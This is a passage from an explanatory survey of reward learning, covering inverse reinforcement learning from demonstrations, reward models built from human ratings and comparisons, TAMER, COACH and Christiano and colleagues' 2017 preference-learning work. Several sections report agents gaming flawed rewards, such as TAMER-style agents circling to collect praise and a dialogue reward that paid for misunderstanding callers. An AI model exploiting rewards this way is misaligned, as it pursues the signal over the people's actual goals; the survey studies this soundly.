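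The two researchers proved that an agent can minimise its expected loss of return by optimising the mean of the possible rewards, weighted by their probability given the observed behaviour. They also showed that Ng and Russell's method is equivalent to choosing the single most probable reward under a prior that favours values near zero. In simulated environments of 10 to 1,000 states, with experts that were good but not optimal, the Bayesian method came closer to the true reward than Ng and Russell's. But if two rewards predict the same behaviour, no observation can change their relative probability, which then depends only on the prior.

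### Maximum entropy and 25 taxi drivers

Ziebart and colleagues returned to feature matching and added a rule for choosing among the possible matches. Of all the probability distributions over paths with the right average features, they chose the one with the highest *entropy*, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Any other choice would build in a preference between paths that the features do not support. Where actions have certain results, the distribution is

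P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

where ζ is a path, f(ζ) lists its total features and θ their weights. Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ · f) over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. If only two paths exist, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

Training adjusts θ to make the recorded paths as probable as possible. The gradient, the direction in which to change θ, is simply

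(average features in the recordings) − (average features that the model predicts)

If drivers average 2 left turns per trip and the model predicts 3, the gradient for left turns is −1, so training lowers the reward for left turns. Training stops when the two averages agree, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee then applies. Listing every path would take far too long, so the algorithm works backwards from the destination to find the probability of each choice at each junction, then forwards to find how often the model's predicted trips use each road.

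The Bayesian formula spreads probability over individual actions, which can make equally good routes unequally likely. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch. The action-based model splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so the separate route gets half and the other two get a quarter each. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third.

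To test the method, the researchers collected GPS recordings from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers over 12 weeks, more than 100,000 miles in all. Their map had over 300,000 road segments, with 22 features such as road type, speed, number of lanes and kind of turn. After removing trips that were too short, circular or noisy, they trained on a fifth of the remainder and tested on 7,403 trips. Each method received the start and destination of a test trip and predicted its route:

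| Method | Average distance shared with the real route | Trips with at least 90% shared |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin (the driver's route should clearly beat all others) | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-based model, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Most of the improvement over predicting the fastest route comes from learning any costs at all. Maximum entropy adds only about one percentage point of shared distance over the next-best method. Nearly half the trips still differed from the predicted route by more than a tenth of their length. The test also checks only the predicted routes, not the weights used to predict them.

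The formula also needs care when outcomes depend partly on chance, because a high reward does not make an outcome likely. A gambler's winning night, for example, has a high reward but may be rare. Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation that works if randomness has little effect on behaviour. In 2010, Ziebart and co-authors replaced it with *maximum causal entropy*, in which each choice depends only on what the agent has seen so far.

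### Neural networks, and which of them leave a usable reward

The earlier methods needed a list of features, and most had to solve the whole environment again for each candidate reward. Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Abbeel dealt with both problems in *Guided Cost Learning* (2016). They computed the reward with a neural network and estimated Z from sampled trajectories instead of summing over all paths. They improved the sampling policy as the reward model learned, so that more of the samples were trajectories the reward model scored highly. A robot trained this way learned to place dishes in a rack and to pour from a cup. The learned reward could be reused, but new policies trained on it from scratch succeeded at pouring much less often than the original policy.

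Finn and other colleagues then showed that this procedure is a form of *generative adversarial network*, in which one network produces imitations and a second, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real examples. Yu and colleagues give the discriminator as

D(τ) = [exp(R(τ)) / Z] / [exp(R(τ)) / Z + q(τ)]

where τ is a trajectory and q(τ) the probability that the current policy produces it. D is the estimated probability that τ came from the expert. Because R sits inside the formula, training the discriminator also trains a reward model.

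Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon used an ordinary discriminator in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016). Their policy earned reward for actions that the discriminator classified as the expert's, and it learned to imitate simulated walking and running from few demonstrations. When imitation succeeds, however, the discriminator cannot distinguish the policy from the expert. It then outputs one half everywhere on the expert's path, so it is useless as a reward for training another agent.

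Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Levine introduced *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* in 2017 to learn rewards that could be reused in new environments. It evaluates single steps, because whole trajectories give noisy estimates, and replaces R with a learned function f. Yu and colleagues note that f becomes the expert's *advantage*, the amount by which an action is better than the expert's average from that state. An advantage is a poor reward for a new environment because it depends on the old environment's layout. In a maze whose only gap is on the left, going left has the higher advantage, and an agent rewarded for going left will keep doing so after the gap is moved to the right.

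Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The terms in h have the form of potential-based shaping and can capture the directions for the old maze, leaving g as the reward. g equals the true reward up to a constant under certain conditions, including that the true reward depends only on the state and that each action always has the same result in a given state. In tests, an agent trained on g found the moved gap. A simulated four-legged robot trained on g also learned to walk with two legs disabled, though less well than with the true reward. Versions whose reward depended on the action failed at both tasks.

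### Many rewards for the same behaviour

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) addresses the problem seen in the corridor, that rewards which fit the same behaviour may lead to different policies in a new environment. It proposes planning with the centroid, or average, of a bounded part of the *feasible set*, which contains all the rewards that fit the behaviour. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli) aims to estimate the whole set from recordings and postpone the choice of reward. This avoids claiming more than the data can show, but the choice must still be made before an agent can act.

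Joar Skalse and colleagues measured the ambiguity in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, which also extended the shaping theorem. They asked what an observer with unlimited data would still not know about the reward. If the expert always acts optimally, much of the reward stays uncertain, because the observer never learns how much worse the rejected actions were. An expert who errs less often when the stakes are higher reveals much more, but the observer still cannot detect potential-based shaping, or shifts of reward between an action's possible results that leave the average reward unchanged. Neither affects the best policy in the original environment, though both can affect it in an environment where actions have other consequences.

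Random choice thus helps the observer, as long as the observer knows how the randomness works. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* objects to the standard example of a constant reward on this ground. A constant reward can explain any optimal policy, but under maximum entropy it predicts aimless behaviour, so it cannot explain someone who reliably heads for the exit. For such an agent, with π(a | s) as its policy and λ as the amount of randomness, every reward that fits has the form

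r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

where v may give any number to each state. The uncertainty has shrunk to one number per state, but any choice of those numbers fits perfectly.

Observing the person in a second environment can remove most of the remaining ambiguity about the reward. The same reward must then satisfy two such equations, with different policies and different probabilities for the next state. *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that observing two policies can determine the reward up to a constant if the environments differ enough. The door added to the corridor works on the same principle. The proof assumes that the person has the same reward in both environments and chooses as the formula describes.

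Recovered rewards need careful checking, because two rewards with different values can favour the same behaviour, and a bad policy may result from the training rather than the reward. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* introduces a distance between rewards that ignores differences in shaping and scale and can be computed without training a policy. Researchers can use it to check a recovered reward in simulations, where they know the true one.

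### A wrong model of the person

Every method so far assumes some link between what people want and what they do. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, asked what happens if the observer must learn that link too. They describe behaviour as the result of a reward and a *planner*, which turns any reward into a policy. The person who always goes to room B may like B and plan well, may hate B and plan so badly that she always picks the worst option, or may want nothing and go to B by habit.

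Further observation cannot separate these explanations. If a planner that perfectly maximises a reward R produces some behaviour, a planner that perfectly minimises −R produces the same behaviour in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any reward, some planner would produce the observed behaviour. They also showed that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual remedy in science, does not help, because the absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be. An accurate account of human wishes and mistakes would take a lot of code, far more than adding a minus sign.

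The theorem shows that inferring people's wishes from their behaviour requires assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that these assumptions cannot be derived from the behaviour itself. The results for several environments also depend on such an assumption, because they take the planner as given. The theorem doesn't show that people's wishes are unknowable, since people infer one another's wishes every day.

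One reply is to build known human weaknesses into the planner. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman (2016) simulated a person who sets out for a vegetarian café but gives in to temptation when she passes a doughnut shop. An observer who assumes steady rationality concludes that she wanted doughnuts, while one who allows for temptation can infer that she would rather have reached the café. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) treats false beliefs similarly. It estimates agents' beliefs along with their rewards, assuming that they understand the structure of a task but may be wrong about its details. It tests the method on a simulated neuroscience task in which the agent catches fireflies in virtual reality. In a 2019 study, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data. They needed either some tasks with known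 rewards or the assumption that people are close to optimal, and the improvement was modest.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Skalse and Alessandro Abate studied how accurate the assumed planner has to be. An observer who misjudges only how often the expert slips will still recover a reward with the right best policy. But none of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how the environment responds. Suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.9 per day is indifferent between 9 coins today and a book tomorrow, so the book is worth 10 coins to her. An assistant that assumes a factor of 0.8 values the book at 9/0.8 = 11.25 coins, and will overpay by 1 coin if it buys her the book for 11. In a sequel, Skalse and Abate showed that even mild errors in the model can produce very large errors in the reward. Arora and Doshi's survey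 of the field (2018) describes extensions for incomplete models and faulty perception, so these conditions are common enough in practice.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

Like most methods, Ramachandran and Amir's assumes an expert whose policy doesn't change. But someone who has just moved to a city takes bad routes for weeks, and an observer who assumes her policy is fixed will mistake her early detours for preferences. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, modelled the human as a learner. In some small examples, the observer could infer more from a learner than from a person with fixed habits, because a learner's response to each new experience is evidence of what she values. The observer inferred preferences poorly when its model ignored the learning.

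*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) establishes limits on what an observer can infer from a learner's actions without seeing her rewards. In one case, the only assumption is that she eventually does about as well on average as the best fixed choice. The observer can then find out what is best for her by predicting that her latest choice is her favourite. The total loss from these predictions is at most 1 more than her own loss from learning. But no method can guarantee recovering how much she values the other choices. If three films are worth 1, 0.9 and 0 to a viewer, she may settle on the first and watch nothing else, just as she would if they were worth 1, 0.1 and 0.

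The second case is a learner who keeps making mistakes, but less often when they would lose her more reward. She chooses a film with probability proportional to exp(βR), and her estimate of R gradually becomes correct. With β = 5, she eventually watches the second film 61% as often as the first if it is worth 0.9, and about 1% as often if it is worth 0.1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer who fixes the sum of the rewards can recover them by counting her choices. The proof assumes that her mistakes follow this formula and that the observer knows β, which are strong assumptions for a real person.

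### Demonstrations in text

Language models learn from demonstrations when developers train them to reproduce good answers word by word. Markus Wulfmeier and colleagues at Google DeepMind treated this as an imitation problem in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Each word, or part of a word, is an action, and the next state is the text with that word added. The environment is therefore fully known, which removes one of the errors that Skalse and Abate warn about. Wulfmeier's method produced a reward and, compared with ordinary training on the same examples, matched or improved task performance and gave more varied answers.

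Hao Sun and Mihaela van der Schaar (2024) applied adversarial methods to text in *Inverse-RLignment*. They pointed out that a discriminator comparing human answers with a model's answers can succeed by recognising human style, and the resulting reward then favours answers that sound human over answers that are good. They suggested comparing two sets of machine-written answers instead, one from before and one from after the model was trained on the demonstrations.

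Language models can also serve as the expert. Jared Joselowitz and colleagues (2024) inferred rewards from the output of models that others had trained to avoid toxic language. The best of these rewards agreed with human judgements of toxicity about 80% of the time. More than one reward fitted the models' behaviour, even though the researchers could generate as much of it as they wanted.

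## Rewards learned from human ratings and comparisons, 1997 to 2016

From the late 1990s, researchers turned people's judgements of how well a system had performed into rewards for telephone assistants, chat characters and robots. Learning from demonstrations requires someone who can do the task. A caller to a telephone service cannot show how to run it, but she can say afterwards whether the call went well.

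### Callers' satisfaction as a reward

In 1997, Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed a formula for predicting how satisfied callers are with a spoken dialogue system. One of their examples compares two agents that give out Italian train times. One confirms each detail with a separate question, which makes the call about twice as long but more often leads to the right train. Earlier researchers could measure both effects but had no way to tell which mattered more. PARADISE lets the callers' own ratings decide:

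performance = α · N(κ) − w₁ · N(c₁) − w₂ · N(c₂) − …

- κ (kappa) measures success at the task. It compares the details exchanged in the call with the correct ones and corrects for chance. If 79.5% match and chance alone would give 7.9%, κ is (0.795 − 0.079) / (1 − 0.079), or about 0.78.
- c₁, c₂ and so on are costs, such as the number of utterances or the number spent repairing misunderstandings.
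- N puts all the measures on one scale by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation.
- α and the w's are weights. Linear regression picks the weights that best predict the satisfaction callers report in a survey.

Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with invented data for 16 callers. The regression gave task success a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78. It dropped call length because the long calls were mostly the ones with many repairs. The agent that skipped the separate questions scored higher overall, although it got the details right less often.

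Once the weights are known, the formula can predict satisfaction without a survey, so it can also serve as a reward. Walker (2000), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, used it this way to train ELVIS, an assistant that read people their email over the phone. ELVIS could lead the caller through fixed questions or let her take the initiative. It also had three ways to summarise a folder and three ways to handle a request that matched several messages. For training, 73 people made three calls each to a version that chose at random. The regression on these 219 dialogues gave

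performance = 0.27 · completion + 0.54 · recognition − 0.09 · interruptions + 0.15 · rejections

Completion records whether the caller said she had finished the task, and recognition measures how well ELVIS understood her. A rejection is a reply such as "I didn't understand you". The formula explained 39% of the variation in satisfaction, and about as much in dialogues that weren't used to fit it.

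The positive weight on rejections looks odd because it means that, among calls alike in the other three measures, callers were happier when ELVIS failed to understand them more often. This is possibly because the recognition score already took rejections into account. Such a weight does no harm when the formula is used only to predict satisfaction, but an agent trained on the formula earns reward for rejecting what callers say. ELVIS had little chance to exploit this because Walker did not let it vary how it handled rejections.

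Each dialogue received its predicted performance as a reward at the end and 0 before that. Walker used the logs to estimate how likely each choice was to lead to each next state, then worked backwards to compute the values. The best policy was to lead the caller, summarise briefly, and start reading the first matching message at once. Letting callers lead produced shorter calls, but ELVIS interpreted callers' speech less accurately.

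Six new people then made 18 calls to the trained system. Their average satisfaction was 31.7, against 27.5 in the training calls, and the difference was barely significant (p = 0.047). But only completion improved among the four measures in the reward. Recognition and the rejection rate stayed about the same, and interruptions per call doubled. The new callers may have been easier to please.

Walker also noted that what ELVIS could learn depended on the choice of reward. Callers could finish their tasks with any of the strategies, so a reward for task completion alone would not have distinguished one strategy from another.

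Walker, Candace Kamm and Diane Litman also tried PARADISE on a voice-dialling system and a train-timetable system. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports that its predictions carried over much better to the timetable system, and that the formula could not distinguish between groups of users. *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) reports that researchers were by then using PARADISE mostly as a baseline for newer methods.

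### From ratings to an order, and from an order to questions

Ratings are hard to use as rewards because one person's 5 may be another's 4, and the step from 2 to 3 may not be worth as much as the step from 6 to 7. *Preference-learning based inverse reinforcement learning for dialog control* (Sugiyama, Meguro and Minami, 2012) therefore used only the order of the ratings. If a rater gave one dialogue a 6 and another a 4, the method recorded that the first was better. It then searched for a reward function under which the better dialogue of each pair had the higher predicted total reward.

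This also lets the method learn from mediocre dialogues, which researchers have to discard when they use ordinary inverse reinforcement learning because it treats every recording as equally good. The data were conversations in which one person listened attentively to another. The method outperformed both ordinary inverse reinforcement learning and training on the raw ratings, but it was tested on recordings, not with an agent in live conversation. The two raters ordered pairs of dialogues the same way only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

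Another problem is that a system in daily use has to keep asking people for ratings. Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016), in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, trained a reward model and a policy together on live calls about restaurants in Cambridge. They point out that PARADISE requires information about whether the caller completed her task, and in a real service the task is rarely known. Callers' own reports are unreliable too. Someone told to get an address and a phone number may forget the address and still report success.

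Their system worked as follows:

1. A neural network compresses the finished call into 64 numbers.
2. The reward model estimates the probability that the caller would rate the call a success. It is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that also gives the uncertainty of each estimate, and it allows for some ratings being wrong.
3. If the probability lies between 15% and 85%, the system asks the caller whether she found everything she was looking for, and adds her answer to the training data. Otherwise it relies on its own estimate.
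4. The policy receives 20 for a success and 0 for a failure, minus 1 for each turn of the call.

The system with the reward model asked callers for feedback more often at the start of training. Over 850 calls, it asked about 150 times, while a rival system that relied on callers' reports asked on every call. Both had a success rate of about 91% between calls 400 and 500. Over the remaining 350 calls, the system with the reward model stayed at 90.9% and the rival fell to 87.1%, probably because it treated careless answers as accurate.

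Almost all of the reward model's errors were failed calls that it counted as successes. Across three training runs, it relied on its own estimate for 2,096 calls. Callers rated 204 of these as failures, but the model counted nearly half of them, about 98, as successes, and the policy received a bonus for each. Su and colleagues attribute this to the improving policy, which left the model with few failures to learn from. A Dyna agent that overestimates a reward discovers the error when it acts on the estimate and receives the actual reward. This system could have asked the caller, but it didn't because the model was confident in its estimates for those calls.

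### Cobot, and what people do with a reward button

A rating at the end of a call does not identify which of the system's actions was good. Other researchers let people reward an agent while it acted. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues put a learning agent into LambdaMOO, a text-based online community, in May 2000. Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as starting a topic, introducing two users or staying silent. Users could type commands to reward or punish it, and it also counted a hug or a spank as a weaker signal.

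Over five months, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, or about one for every twenty actions. The researchers gave each user a separate value function and combined those of the users present. Cobot could then adapt to whoever was there, and a few enthusiastic trainers could not determine how it treated everyone else.

Cobot learned to act on users' preferences when those preferences were clear. Yet its average reward fell over time, which would normally mean that learning had failed. Isbell and colleagues attribute the fall to users growing bored with actions they had once enjoyed and to satisfied users no longer giving feedback. Unlike a game's scoring, human feedback may decline because the agent has learned well.

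Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal studied how people use rewards to teach in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006). Volunteers taught a simulated robot to bake a cake by sending it positive and negative rewards. They gave more positive rewards than negative ones, and many also used rewards to suggest what the robot should do next, for example by rewarding an object it had not yet picked up. A standard algorithm credits such a reward to the robot's last action. When Thomaz and Breazeal added a separate way to give guidance, the robot learned faster.

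### TAMER

W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone designed an algorithm around human signals in 2008 and extended it in 2009. They called it TAMER, for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. A TAMER agent receives no reward from the environment. It learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the signal a human trainer would give for action a in state s:

1. The agent takes the action with the highest Ĥ in the current state.
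2. The trainer watches and may press a button for approval or disapproval.
3. The agent divides the signal h among its recent actions, because people need time to react.
4. It adjusts Ĥ to reduce the error h − [c₁Ĥ(s₁, a₁) + c₂Ĥ(s₂, a₂) + …], where each c is the share of credit that an action receives.

If trainers take 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react and the agent acts every 0.2 seconds, a signal could refer to any of three actions, and each gets a third of the credit. *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (2019) lists this division of credit as one of TAMER's four main modules.

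Unlike an ordinary reinforcement learner, TAMER doesn't add up predicted signals over the future. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the original TAMER as setting the discount factor γ to 0, so that only the next signal counts. According to *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (2021), TAMER assumes that the trainer has already taken the long term into account. A trainer who approves of a step towards the exit does so because she knows where it leads. Her signal is then closer to a value than to a reward, and adding up values makes an agent linger, as in the corridor example.

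In Tetris, people trained TAMER agents within three games to clear dozens of lines per game. Other methods learned far more slowly at first, but after thousands of games the best of them cleared hundreds of thousands of lines. Because TAMER receives no reward from the game, it cannot detect when its trainer's feedback is poor.

### Agents that circled for praise

An agent that looks only one step ahead can't plan a route through places the trainer has not commented on, or find a better route than hers. Knox and Stone therefore tested agents that add up the predicted signals over future steps. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), they reported that agents with a high discount factor often failed to reach the goal in a small grid world. Instead, the agents went round in loops that brought more praise than criticism.

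This happens because trainers reward generously. Suppose a trainer gives 1 for each step towards the exit of the five-cell corridor and −0.5 for each step back, and the episode ends at the exit. An agent in cell 4 with γ = 0.9 can leave and receive 1. If it instead steps back to cell 3 and forward again, it receives −0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.4 per round trip, or a discounted total of about 2.1 if it repeats this forever. Since 2.1 is more than 1, the agent never leaves. With γ = 0, it walks straight out, because the forward step has the highest predicted signal in every cell.

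A stricter trainer who gives −1 for each step back would avoid the trap, because a round trip would then lose reward. Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle rode in circles because of the same trap. They could correct their formula, but few trainers know that their praise must balance their criticism exactly.

In 2013, Knox and Stone partly fixed this problem by removing the end of the episode. If the agent reaches the exit and then continues from cell 1, it can receive a reward of 1 at every step by always walking forward, for a discounted total of 10, so it no longer gains by circling. In their experiments, agents trained this way could look far ahead and still reach the goal. The fix depends on the trainer giving more praise per step for the useful route than for any loop.

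### COACH

TAMER and its variants assume that a trainer's signal depends only on the state and the action. James MacGlashan and colleagues disputed this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). They showed people agents that behaved well, moderately or badly, and found that the feedback for an action depended on how the agent had been behaving. A dog trainer may similarly praise a clumsy sit in the first week and ignore or correct it in the third. A function Ĥ(s, a) assigns the clumsy sit a single value, so updating it can only average the old praise with the new criticism or give the praise less weight over time.

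Their algorithm, COACH, instead treats the signal as an estimate of the action's advantage over the current policy's average. For example, an agent in cell 4 of the corridor might go forward or stay put with equal probability. The value of cell 4 under this policy is about 0.91 and going forward earns 1, so the advantage of going forward is 0.09. Once the agent always goes forward, the value of cell 4 is 1, so the advantage of going forward is 0 and the advantage of staying put is −0.1. Trainers give this pattern of feedback when they stop praising a step that the agent has mastered but still object to mistakes.

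COACH uses each signal f to change the policy directly:

change in the policy's parameters ∝ f × ∇ log π(a | s)

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient. Praise makes the action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. The algorithm doesn't add up future signals, so the agent gains nothing by going in circles to collect praise. MacGlashan and colleagues showed that COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, if the feedback depends on the policy in this way. They also used it to teach several behaviours to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later extended it to agents that learn from screen images in the game Minecraft.

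COACH has no reward model, so it lacks some of the advantages of one. A reward model can be used to keep training an agent when the human trainer is away, or to train a second agent. In COACH, the trainer's feedback rates an action against what the agent usually does, so it goes out of date as soon as the agent improves.

### Comparing one attempt with another

Other researchers asked people to compare two attempts. The usual reason, given by Su and colleagues, is that people are better at relative judgements than at absolute scores. Comparisons also partly correct for generous trainers, because a trainer who likes everything gives higher ratings but still makes the same choice between two attempts. When she compares complete attempts, she prefers one that reaches the exit to one that circles for ever.

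Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag worked on robots whose designers could neither write a reward nor demonstrate the behaviour. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), the robot repeats four steps:

1. It carries out a new policy while the expert watches.
2. The expert says whether this attempt was better than the best one so far.
3. The robot refits a function that scores whole attempts, so that the attempts the expert preferred score higher.
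4. It searches for a policy with a high predicted score, with some allowance for trying new behaviour, and returns to step 1.

The method scored each attempt with a weighted sum of its features. It only required the preferred attempt to score higher by a margin, while later reward models usually use the Bradley-Terry formula. The tasks involved simulated robots, including one in a maze and a pair that had to explore together.

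In *APRIL* (2012), the three researchers reduced the number of questions the expert had to answer. Suppose 16 scoring functions are equally plausible. If eight favour attempt A and eight favour attempt B, an error-free answer rules out half of them. If 15 favour A, the answer will probably rule out only one. APRIL considers the quality of the attempts as well as how evenly they split the scoring functions. It picks the new attempt that maximises the expected score of whichever attempt the expert will prefer, so it doesn't waste questions on distinguishing between two bad policies. The method needed a few dozen comparisons to learn to drive an underpowered car up a hill and to plan doses in a simulated cancer treatment.

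Johannes Fürnkranz and colleagues compared actions in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012). Their program starts from a given state, tries each action in simulation, continues with the current policy and compares the outcomes. Without using any reward, it then fits a model that ranks the actions in each state, and the improved policy takes the top-ranked action. In their version of the cancer task, a treatment that keeps the patient alive is preferred to one that doesn't. If the patient survives under both treatments, one is preferred only if it leaves both a smaller tumour and less toxicity. Otherwise the program records no preference. This way, nobody has to decide how many units of toxicity equal a death, or force a choice between options that may not be comparable.

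This method did not select which comparisons to ask for, and it needed a great many. Five actions make ten pairs per state, so 100 states require 1,000 comparisons, and chance effects may require repeating them. A simulator can supply that many comparisons, but a person would soon give up.

In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli asked an expert to compare two short runs from the same state, instead of the longer attempts used in earlier work. Their method assumes that the expert has an ideal policy in mind and tends to prefer the run closer to it. It assigns a probability to each possible ideal policy and updates these probabilities after each answer. It then asks about two runs on which the plausible policies disagree, or about the pair whose answer should change the probabilities most. On four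 standard control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, questions chosen in these ways were much more efficient than random ones.

Christian Daniel and colleagues returned to numerical ratings in *Active Reward Learning* (2014) to train a robot arm to grasp objects. No sensor reliably measures whether a grasp is good, so a person rated some of the attempts. The algorithm selected the attempts whose ratings would be most informative for improving the robot's policy, and a Gaussian process learned to predict the ratings from measurements of the outcome. The learned reward also worked for a similar grasping task.

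Daniel and colleagues used human ratings, but the experiments with comparisons usually replaced the human expert with a program that answered according to the true objective. Such a program applies the same standard to every question, whereas Cobot's users and the callers in Cambridge could get bored, forget what they had been asked to look for, or change their standards.

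## Reward models for deep reinforcement learning, 2017 and 2018

By 2017, agents built from deep neural networks could learn to play video games from screen pixels, but they needed hundreds or thousands of hours of play, too much for a trainer to watch and judge. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people judge less than 1% of an agent's experience and used a reward model to score the rest.

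Christiano and five colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind extended the comparison methods of Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag to much harder tasks. The earlier tasks had either a few states or machines with four independent ways of moving, and relied on hand-written features. The new tasks included simulated bodies with dozens of ways of moving, and Atari games with no hand-written features. The idea of comparing short runs instead of whole attempts came from Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli. Christiano's group collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group, but used less than ten times as much human time.

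Short runs are difficult to compare because the two clips a person sees usually start in different situations. Wilson's program could reset the simulator so that both runs began in the same state, but a game-playing agent can't do this.

### Three processes at once

The system has a policy and a reward model, both of them neural networks, and runs three processes in parallel:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more predicted reward.
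2. The system takes pairs of clips from the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. She picks the better clip, calls a tie, or says that she can't compare them.
3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model to fit the answers.

The processes don't have to wait for one another. The first passes clips to the second, the second passes answers to the third, and the policy always uses the latest version of the reward model.

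People took three to five seconds per answer, so an experiment needed between half an hour and five hours of human work. Christiano and colleagues estimated that, for an Atari game, 5,000 answers cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and computing cost about $25. They concluded that asking even fewer questions would not save much more.

### From comparisons to a reward

The reward model gives a number to each step of a clip. Let S₁ and S₂ be the totals for two clips. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns them into a probability:

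P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(S₁) / [exp(S₁) + exp(S₂)] = 1 / [1 + exp(S₂ − S₁)]

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two clips' reward totals. If the totals are 3 and 1, the model predicts that people prefer clip 1 with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or 0.881, and totals of 103 and 101 give the same probability. Chess ratings work in a similar way, since the gap between two players' Elo ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

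Training looks for the reward model that makes the recorded answers as probable as possible, which means minimising the *cross-entropy loss*:

loss = − sum over all comparisons of [ μ₁ log P(clip 1 preferred) + μ₂ log P(clip 2 preferred) ]

Here μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0 if the person chose clip 1, and the reverse if she chose clip 2. Both are 0.5 for a tie, and the system discards pairs she couldn't compare. In the example, choosing clip 1 adds 0.127 to the loss and choosing clip 2 adds 2.127. The gradient raises S₁ in proportion to 1 − 0.881 = 0.119 after the expected answer, clip 1, and lowers it in proportion to 0.881 after the unexpected answer, clip 2. The gradient is therefore about seven times as large after the unexpected answer.

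This is a problem when the surprising answer is only a slip of the finger. If the totals differ by 10, the formula gives the wrong answer a probability of about 0.00005, and a single slip adds 10 to the loss. People make some mistakes however obvious the right choice is, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random. Half of the random answers go to each clip, so the corrected probability is 0.9 × P + 0.05. In the example, it falls from 0.881 to 0.843. No answer can have a probability below 5%, which limits the loss from a slip to about 3.

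"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) trained three reward models in most experiments, each on a different random sample of the comparisons, and averaged their outputs after putting them on the same scale. The system also used this *ensemble* to select which clips people compared. It drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and showed people those on which the three models disagreed most. Disagreement is a much cruder guide than APRIL's estimate of how useful each answer would be, and in some tasks pairs picked at random worked better.

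### Learning without seeing the score

All the benchmark tasks had a programmed reward, which the researchers hid from the agents and used only to grade them. They covered the score on the Atari screen with a black patch. They also gave the agents no signal when an episode ended, because an agent could learn about the task without human feedback by noticing, for example, that episodes end when it falls over.

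On eight tasks with simulated robots, agents trained on 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward, although their training was less steady. When a program answered the comparisons according to the true reward, agents did about as well as with human answers on some tasks and needed half as many comparisons on others. Each result with human answers comes from a single run, so small differences between people and the program mean little.

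Agents trained with 1,400 of the program's answers did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward, even though the program based its answers only on that reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped. It gave agents positive feedback for behaviour that usually comes before a high reward, so they could start learning earlier.

People can also add useful shaping. For a four-legged robot called Ant, contractors were instructed to judge first whether the robot was standing upright and only then its speed. Agents trained on the contractors' answers clearly beat agents trained on the program's answers. The true reward already included a handwritten bonus for staying upright, but that bonus helped less.

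The seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons per game. Agents trained on the program's answers matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning in BeamRider and Pong, reached that level more slowly in Seaquest and Q\*bert, and fell short of it in Space Invaders and Breakout. Agents trained on human answers often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer answers from the program. In Q\*bert, agents trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

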